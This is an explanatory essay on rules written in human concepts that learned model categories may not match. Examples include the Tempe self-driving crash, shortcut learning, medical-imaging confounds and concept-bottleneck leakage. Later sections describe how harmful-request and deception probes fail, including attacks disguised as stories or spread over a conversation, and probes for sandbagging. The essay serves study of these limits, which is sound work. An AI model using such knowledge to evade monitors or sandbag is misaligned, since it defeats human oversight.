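# Requirements stated in human concepts that a model may not share

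## Rules in human words and categories a model learns for itself

People who build or regulate AI systems usually write their requirements in ordinary words. For example, a car must stop for pedestrians, a hiring tool must ignore gender, and a chatbot must produce nothing harmful. "Pedestrian", "gender" and "harmful" stand for human concepts, the categories that the designers have in mind. A system that learns from data forms its own groupings, called learned categories, and its designers then attach the human word to one of them. If that learned category differs from the human concept, the system can satisfy a rule, or pass a check of it, without achieving what the rule was meant to secure.

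### The collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

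The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software then had to classify the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist, or "other", the class for anything unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Where the software expected the object to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
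| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The class "pedestrian" never appears in the table. The software used fixed rules to derive the predictions in the last column from the class. Most classes had a "goal", meaning a presumed direction of travel, so the software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. An "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal, although the software could extrapolate a crossing from her observed speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it several times treated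 a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency. After that second, braking within the permitted limit could not prevent a collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the data don't show whether the slowdown had started by the time the operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

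The NTSB's findings allow a rough split between the learned and hand-written parts of the failure, though the NTSB did not make that split itself. The unstable classification is the kind of error a trained classifier makes. The list of goals, the discarded history and the delay before braking look like hand-written design. Only one of the NTSB's three reasons for the wrong path prediction, the failure to identify her as a pedestrian, concerns classification. The other two are the discarded history and the absence of jaywalking from the goals a pedestrian could have.

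In one sentence of the report's factual section, the investigators attribute both the misclassification and the wrong predicted path to the lack of a crosswalk. If that is literally right, the car's category was closer to "person at a place where people cross" than to "person on foot". But in the later analysis they treat the two errors separately, and write that the system could identify pedestrians in general but would not expect them to cross mid-block. Uber later changed the path rules, and in a simulation a September 2018 version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Since that version got both the class and the path right, the simulation does not show how much each error contributed to the crash.

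The crash also had causes other than the car's categories. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. But if the car had been given the rule "brake for any pedestrian in your path", an auditor checking its log would have found no violation, because the log contains no pedestrian.

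The four classes and the goals attached to them were part of the software's *ontology*, the set of objects, properties and variables that an agent or a person uses to model the world. Someone walking a bicycle fits awkwardly into this ontology.

### How a network comes by its categories

A neural network learns its categories during training, without anyone writing them down. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces the answer. The list at some middle layer, usually written z, is the model's *representation* of the photograph. During training, a formula called the loss scores how wrong each answer is, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find which way to adjust each weight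 to reduce the loss.

Human meanings affect what a model learns in training only if they happen to lower the loss. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that training favors neither of two features that reduce the loss equally well. If every horse in the training photographs stands on grass, and nothing else does, a model can identify the horse photographs by detecting either horses or grass.

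People also use the word "representation" loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates four properties that are often confused. An internal state may carry information about something; the information may be useful for the system's task; it may be in a format that later stages could easily use; and later stages may actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. The retina's output carries information about the identity of the object in view, but it needs much more processing before a simple decoder could extract that identity. A rat's brain could encode the texture of a maze wall in an easily readable format even if texture is irrelevant to finding the food.

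Researchers need *concept labels* to connect a representation with a human word. These annotations record whether a concept is present in each example, such as whether a bird has black wings or an X-ray shows bone spurs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that they may come from experts, as in a radiologist's notes, or from automated pipelines. In either case, a label records a judgment about one example but not the definition the annotator had in mind.

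With labels in hand, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a concept from the model's representation. The simplest kind computes

score = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

which means that it multiplies each number in z by the matching number in a list v, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A high score counts as "concept present", and people then speak of v as the model's direction for "horse" or "gender". The probe is an instrument that someone attaches from outside, however, and it can succeed by reading information that the model itself never touches.

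In a *concept bottleneck model*, one function, g, maps the input x to scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and another, f, maps those scores to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training minimises a combination of two losses, one for wrong answers and one for wrong concepts. This design lets a person correct the scores. For example, a radiologist who has spotted bone spurs can set that concept to "present" and let f recompute the diagnosis. But a score can carry more information than the true value of the concept it is named after, a defect that researchers call leakage.

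### Where a requirement can attach

Designers can require a system to give only answers that comply with a logical rule written over named concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of systems that join neural networks to logic, points out that designers expect the names to fix the symbols' meanings, while the network can learn any meanings that produce the right answers. In the paper's driving example, a car can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop whenever it should. Formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true applies to real pedestrians only if the symbol tracks them.

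Alternatively the requirement can apply to the representation. Fel and colleagues state it as a constraint on training:

minimise R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights and R for its error on the task. ω measures how badly the model violates the rule, judged from its internal numbers, and ε is the most violation the designers will tolerate. In practice they minimise R + λω, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a finite λ may not enforce the constraint exactly. A larger λ doesn't help if the probe or direction used to compute ω has picked up something other than the intended concept, because training then penalises the wrong thing.

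A requirement can also be part of an agent's goal. Designers then have to use terms from the agent's ontology to describe the state of the world it should bring about. The standard example is an agent built to make diamonds that later adopts a new theory of physics, under which its old definition of "diamond" no longer clearly applies to anything.

### What a résumé screener may know

A firm that forbids its résumé screener to consider gender might be forbidding either of two things that Fel and colleagues distinguish. *Expression* is whether a concept is present in a model's outputs or internal representation. *Reliance* is whether the output would change if the concept changed. On their account, the screener may represent the applicant's gender, but its score should stay the same when only the gender is different.

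A toy version makes the difference exact. Let the representation consist of two numbers, years of experience and gender, with gender coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, and let

score = 2 × experience + w × gender

A probe can recover gender perfectly from this representation, whatever the value of w. With w = 0, the score does not depend on gender. With w = −3, a woman needs an extra year and a half of experience to match a man's score. Only the second screener breaks the firm's rule, though both represent gender to the same degree. Fel and colleagues observe that an outside judge can tell from a résumé that it mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it.

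To refuse a harmful request, a chatbot has to recognise the harm, but its reply must not contain any harmful content.

It is unclear what it means for two résumés to differ only in gender. If someone swaps the first name and the pronouns, the career break and the women's college remain, and a screening model may mark the candidate down for those. Lawyers and managers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as deciding by gender, and no measurement inside the network will settle the question. The designers have to say what they mean by "gender" before anyone can measure how much the model relies on it.

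### Four tests of a learned category

When we give a learned category a human name, we claim that the category matches the human concept on cases resembling the training data, that it also matches on new kinds of cases, that it contains nothing besides the concept, and that the model uses the category. A category can meet any of the first three conditions without meeting the next.

A probe meant to detect horses may instead detect the pasture around them, and so do well on typical photographs and badly on unusual ones. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested for this problem by replacing the backgrounds of test images with random scenes that did not contain the concept. Accuracy fell significantly for every probing method tested. The test only reveals reliance on backgrounds, so a probe that passed it could still be relying on another cue, such as a saddle.

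A model that scores the service described in restaurant reviews might give 0.9 when service and food are both good, 0.7 when only the service is good, 0.4 when only the food is good and 0.1 when both are bad. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model judges the service correctly in all four cases, so testing it on a different mix of such reviews will not reveal a problem. But the score also depends on the food, so a manager who ranks waiters by their average score will reward some of them for the cooking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the same pair of attributes and takes from measurement theory the criterion that the score should be independent of a correlated attribute when the target is held fixed. Accuracy cannot detect a violation of this criterion, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls.

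A model can represent a human concept cleanly and still not use it. For example, a driving network might have an internal number that equals 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0 otherwise, while every weight leading from that number to the brakes is zero. A probe would find the concept, even though it has no effect on braking. Baker and colleagues allow for such states, which are useful and usable in principle but have no causal role in what the system does. Finding out whether a model uses a concept requires intervening on it. In a concept bottleneck model, an experimenter can overwrite a concept with its true value and see whether the answer changes as an expert's would. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as an operational test of whether the model uses its concepts correctly.

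*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), an earlier proposal, sets fewer conditions. It requires that a unit in a network activate together with the concept and take over the concept's functional role. By that standard, the paper finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts and questionable evidence that they store them in single units. The two criteria cover agreement and use, but they may not exclude the service score that changes with the food, which is why purity remains a separate test.

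A category can also pass a later test after failing an earlier one. In Tempe, the path planner used the software's classes at every step, but the classes did not match the scene. The results a designer should hope for also depend on the requirement. "Stop for pedestrians" needs a category that passes all four tests, while "Do not decide by gender" needs one that passes on agreement and purity but fails on use. If the category the firm monitors is not really gender, finding that the screener does not use it is little evidence that the requirement is met.

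### Grue

The test on new cases has no natural end, since there are always more of them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show why agreement so far cannot settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

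Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two hypotheses disagree about an emerald first examined after t, which should be green under the first and blue under the second. Anyone can invent any number of words like "grue".

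Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date built into its definition, only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before t and are blue, and to things not so examined that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green": examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so their form gives no reason to prefer one pair for predictions. He concluded that people favour "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it, or words that cover the same things, in far more past predictions than "grue".

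Concept labels, like the entries in the gemologist's notebook, are consistent with more than one category. Ten thousand correctly labelled street scenes support "pedestrian" and "pedestrian in scenes like these, and anything at all elsewhere" equally well. This does not show that networks form such bizarre categories. The categories a network forms depend on its architecture, training procedure and data. An image classifier trained on photographs and a short list of class names gets very little of the history that makes "green" the natural word for a person. A language model trained on billions of sentences by people who say "green" presumably gets much more of it.

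## Categories that match the human one only on familiar data

Networks often learn categories that match the human one on familiar cases but differ from it on new ones, though these categories are rarely as odd as "grue". A common cause is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer on the training data but is not the one the designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separate failures under this name. By its definition, a network that relies on a shortcut does well on fresh data collected in the same way as the training data, but badly after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it is later given.

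In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to sort pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other places, because it had learned the places rather than the shapes.

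### Why training does not single out the intended feature

A little algebra shows how this happens. Let shape be +1 for a star and −1 for a moon. Let place be +3 for the stars' corners and −3 for the moons' corners, the larger number meaning that place stands out more strongly in the input. A very simple model computes

score = a × shape + b × place

and answers "star" if the score is positive. In the training pictures place always equals 3 × shape, so the score is (a + 3b) × shape. The loss therefore depends only on a + 3b. A model that uses shape alone (a = 6, b = 0) and a model that uses place alone (a = 0, b = 2) have exactly the same loss on every picture.

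They have the same loss, so which one the model learns depends on the training procedure. If both weights start at zero, each step changes b three times as much as a, because place is three times as large. So b is always 3a, and place supplies nine tenths of the score. A star in a moon's corner then gets a − 9a = −8a, and the model classifies it as a moon.

Real networks are much more complicated, but they also tend to learn whatever is easiest. What is easiest depends on the architecture, the data, the loss and the training algorithm. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used the corners. They also warn that a larger dataset seldom removes shortcuts, since a million more photographs of cows will mostly show cows on grass. Exposing the shortcut requires collecting or constructing cases where the two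 features conflict, such as the Waterbirds photographs that place water birds on land.

A shortcut produces the same mistake whenever the cue appears without the concept or the concept without the cue, unlike a random error such as misreading a blurred photograph. It also differs from overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and fails even on new examples of the same kind.

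A badly chosen label is a different problem from a category that matches the human one only on familiar data, though the two can occur together. Amazon built a hiring tool that learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues class this as shortcut learning, but if the past decisions favoured men, gender did help to predict the labels, and new decisions by the same managers would have confirmed the model's predictions. Testing on unusual résumés doesn't fix a label that records "whom we hired" when the designers wanted "who would do the job well".

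### A pneumonia detector that could use the hospital

In medicine, the source of an image can predict the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and used images from Indiana as an outside test. The share of images labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

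They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from NIH alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

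The combined score can exceed both separate scores because knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia in a mixed set. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Consider pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of these pairs right. In roughly another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

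A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish emergency department images from inpatient ones. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

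None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers ran an experiment. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the trained network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. Making the hospital a better clue to pneumonia raised the network's score at the two hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

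The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The network trained on the natural mixture also did somewhat better in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, although the margins of error overlap. It had probably learned a good deal about pneumonia, and the shortcut mainly inflated its score on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Differences in labeling also affected the results. At Mount Sinai, the labeling software counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

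Testing a model on outside data can miss a shortcut that also works there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well on every hospital's archive and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency room patients.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Suppose a hospital requires that its diagnostic software "must not use race". Giving the software only the image, which is the obvious way to comply, does not keep out information about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

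The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Prediction stayed above chance when they shrank the images to 4 × 4 pixels, and one ninth of an image usually predicted race almost as well as the whole.

Radiologists do not seem able to identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists with over ten years' experience, who did only marginally better than guessing. A simple classifier using the internal features of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their reports, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. A radiologist who checks such a model's diagnoses therefore cannot tell from the image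 whether the patient's race affected them.

Researchers disagree about what the networks detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound, but predicted race less accurately and transferred poorly between institutions. It attributes the race predictions to other patient characteristics that differ between groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, also concludes that the predictions depend mostly on non-biological factors. Gichoya and colleagues found no such factor that explained their results. If the other two papers are right, a network may detect a mixture of circumstances that correlate with race in a particular hospital, and a monitor for "race" could fail elsewhere, as the pneumonia detector did.

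For the hospital's rule, the more important question is whether a diagnosis depends on race. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, took a network trained only to find disease, froze its weights and trained a new last layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. This shows that the network expresses race, in the previous section's sense, but not that it relies on race. A model can express race even without training on medical images. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that race could be predicted with an AUC of 0.76 from DINOv2, a model pretrained on general images, and 0.78 from a related model pretrained on chest X-rays. A rule against expressing race would thus exclude many models whose training did not require them to learn about it.

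Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested reliance on race more directly in six models. They used linear regression to find the part of each model's representation that race predicts, subtracted it, retrained the disease classifier on what was left and measured the loss in AUC.

| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the representation | Loss in diagnostic AUC after its removal |
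|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Subtracting heart failure made the most difference, even though it was harder to read than sex, which was the easiest attribute to read and made almost no difference. But the subtraction removes only linear information. A small neural network could still read race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91, so the diagnosis could depend on race in ways this test does not detect. A nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking of attributes, with race and sex again at the bottom.

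AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, whereas a hospital acts on a cut-off. If a model's scores run higher for one group, that group gets more false alarms at a shared cut-off, even when the model ranks patients within each group equally well. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn et al., 2026) found this pattern among 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, none of the models showed a significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. The pattern held even for models built on a network with random, untrained weights.

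Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. However, setting a different cut-off for each racial group would use race explicitly. A hospital that wants a model both to ignore race and to make equally many mistakes for every race may have to choose between the two, and the instruction "do not use race" does not make clear which the hospital meant.

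### Probes for harmful requests

Companies that run chatbots face a similar problem with the word "harmful". One safeguard that takes little compute is a probe that reads the model's representation of each request and flags the harmful ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven open language models, using the representation at the last token of each request. The harmless examples came from one public collection of instructions and the harmful examples from a different collection.

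On new examples from the same collections, the probes' accuracy was about 99% or higher. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, the probes for one model, Gemma-3-4b-it, recognised between 7.5% and 34.2%. Across all seven models, the range was 0% to 43%. The same probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar set of harmless requests, so most of their mistakes were harmful requests classified as harmless. Some of this drop could come from a cut-off that did not suit the new data, since accuracy at a fixed cut-off does not show whether harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones.

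Because each class in the training data came from its own collection, a probe could succeed by recognising the collection, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital. To see how much surface wording revealed, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words. These scored 84% to 100% on the familiar data, and usually more than 95%. A high score on this data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm, although the result does not prove that the probes used wording.

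In a second experiment, to test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes for three models correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased a selection of them in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained violent words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

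The language models themselves did much better. When the researchers asked three of them whether a request was safe, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on the collections where the probes had failed. So the models had the information in some form, but the probes had learned to detect something else. The researchers asked only about the original requests, not the "make a bread" versions, so this comparison does not show whether the models would still answer correctly when the wording is misleading.

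### Several kinds of deception

Monitoring for "deceptive" answers is also difficult because people use the word for white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines probes trained on pairs of instructions. The language model receives the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe is trained to identify from the model's representation which instruction preceded the sentence.

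They trained 2,000 such probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, against 2.5% for the choice of factual sentences. A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten test sets. The best single replacement raised this by 0.032, and choosing a probe for each test set from a group aimed at particular kinds of deception raised it by 0.108.

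The larger gain comes partly from hindsight, because the researchers picked the best probe for each test set after seeing the results on that set. They therefore also made test sets for 16 named kinds of deception. The probe designed for a given kind beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases, but was among the three best probes in only 8. The results fit a few overlapping categories of deception better than one general category or 16 separate ones.

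The standard probe also flagged fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe marked its truthful answer about a known fault as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when the model departs from its assigned role. A company that relied on the probe to enforce "do not deceive users" could penalise the model for honest answers.

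A probe trained on one kind of deception can fail on another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two harder cases, a report that conceals insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It reached AUCs of 0.706 and 0.606, respectively. They then broke the representation down into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most, and used labelled examples from the new cases to select sets of about 15 components. With these components, a probe still trained only on role-play reached AUCs of about 0.93 and 0.83.

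The useful information was therefore available, but ordinary training gave much of the weight to directions that did not carry over to the new cases. This is the same problem as in the stars and moons example, but inside a representation. To choose components without examples from the new cases, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each one and judge whether it would generalise. This raised the AUC to 0.881 for insider trading but only 0.662 for sandbagging. They used one language model and one training set, so it is unclear how widely the method works.

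### Probes in use at Google

Probes can still be useful as safeguards despite these failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of the Gemini chatbot. The team replaced the broad word "harmful" with the narrower target of requests for help with cyberattacks, and had security experts label many of the examples. The training data included harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a historical breach. This addresses the weakness that Wang and colleagues found, because violent or suspicious words alone no longer separate the attack requests from the harmless ones.

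The experiments measured how often different detectors missed attacks or raised false alarms on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using test sets that differed from the training data.

| Detector | Missed attacks in very long inputs | Missed attacks spread over a conversation | Missed attacks disguised as stories | False alarms on short, harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
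| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all the word-pieces, so a short request for an attack barely changes the average when the rest of the input is hundreds of thousands of word-pieces of ordinary computer code. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten word-pieces and keeps the highest result. It handled long inputs even though its training data contained none. The linear probe may therefore have learned an adequate category and failed only because of how it combined the scores, so a drop in performance does not necessarily mean that the concepts are mismatched.

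Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked. It cut the share of attacks the probe missed on those inputs to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a detector needs both a suitable design and varied training data. They also tested a combination in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error are wide.

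As the table shows, the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over a conversation and more than two fifths of those disguised as stories. These rates depend partly on the cut-off, which the researchers chose mainly to keep false alarms on ordinary requests rare. But they also report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. Such attackers search for requests on which the learned category and the human one differ.

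## Concept scores that contain more information than the concept

A concept bottleneck model can still use hidden shortcuts, even though f, the function that gives the answer, receives only the scores that g assigns to a short list of named concepts. For example, a bird classifier might score a photograph for "black wings" and 111 other attributes, then predict the species from those 112 scores alone. Whether a bird has black wings is a yes-or-no question, but the score can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can also carry other information that f can learn to use.

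### Training and correcting a bottleneck

Designers can train the two functions in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the inputs, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, in exactly the same way, and f then learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training both learn at once, by minimising

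task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts counts. With λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the result is an ordinary network.

Researchers call a correction to a score, such as the radiologist's for bone spurs, an *intervention* on the concept. If the scores are probabilities, the new value is 0 or 1. Many models instead pass on the raw number from which the probability is computed, and on that scale certainty corresponds to plus or minus infinity. Engineers therefore insert the 5th or 95th percentile of the score's usual values, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Marking bone spurs as present then means setting the score to a number that is high for this model, and f may or may not respond to that number as the radiologist intends.

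### A definition in bits

The formal definition of leakage uses *mutual information*, written I(A;B), which is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. The unit is the bit, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In symbols,

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

where H(B) is the uncertainty about B beforehand and H(B|A) is what remains once A is known.

Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the correct answer to the task. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage:

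- task leakage, when I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)
- inter-concept leakage, when I(Ĉ₁;C₂) > I(C₁;C₂), so that the score for one concept reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true value does.

Suppose the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, half the images show each kind, and the concept is "is a four". If no image shows a four, the true value of the concept is always 0, so it carries no information about parity, and I(C;Y) = 0. But if g gives every even digit a score of 0.1 and every odd digit a score of 0.3, the score determines parity, and I(Ĉ;Y) = 1 bit. Rounding turns both scores into 0, which is the correct concept value for every image, and reduces the information to zero.

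The score for restaurant service that rose when the food was good is a case of inter-concept leakage.

These definitions measure only what a score contains, which is expression and not reliance in the terms used earlier for the résumé screener. For example, independent and sequential training produce the same g, and therefore the same leakage, but f learns from the leaky scores only in sequential training.

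### Digit parity without fours or fives

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built nearly this case with real images. They took handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, removed every four and five, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained one network to produce two scores, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a second network to tell odd from even using only those scores. The correct concept labels were "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

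Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with threes and fours as the missing digits. They got 67.3% from the raw scores and 50.5% from the rounded ones.

Earlier work had attributed leakage to joint training, in which the task loss directly rewards g for passing on extra information that helps with the task. Here, g was trained without parity labels. Lockhart and colleagues illustrate how leakage can still happen with a simpler dataset of four clusters of points on a plane, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two clusters. The correct answers from bottom to top are 0, 1, 0, 1, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help. But a predictor that has learned to separate the upper clusters from the lower ones still gives higher points higher scores. The scores therefore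 keep the clusters in order, and f can learn to label them alternately. f was right 85.6% of the time with raw scores and 49.5% with rounded ones.

The digit images have many more dimensions, but the mechanism is the same. Mahinpei and colleagues found that both scores roughly followed the direction along which the images vary most, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. That direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The first network had never seen a four, so its score was connected to fours only by the label's name and could hardly measure resemblance to one.

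Meaningless concepts work too. In a further experiment, the researchers used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented concepts by splitting the space of possible images in two at random. An image had the concept if it fell on one particular side.

| Number of random concepts | Parity accuracy from yes-or-no values | Parity accuracy from raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
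| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the images themselves reached 99%, so a hundred meaningless concepts preserved most of the useful information. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the middle column that even yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than designers intend. This is true, but it isn't leakage by the definition above if the yes-or-no value is the concept's true value. The answers to a hundred arbitrary questions about an image narrow down which digit it shows.

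Some recent models get their concepts from a vision-language model, which can compare a picture with any text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave such models random strings of letters as concepts, and then terms from Roman law. Accuracy on a set of everyday photographs stayed above 85% with both. In these models, g multiplies the image's representation z by one table of weights, W₁, and f multiplies the result by another, W₂. The answer, W₂W₁z, equals Wz for a single table W. If the list of concepts is long enough, training can reach the same W whatever the concepts are called.

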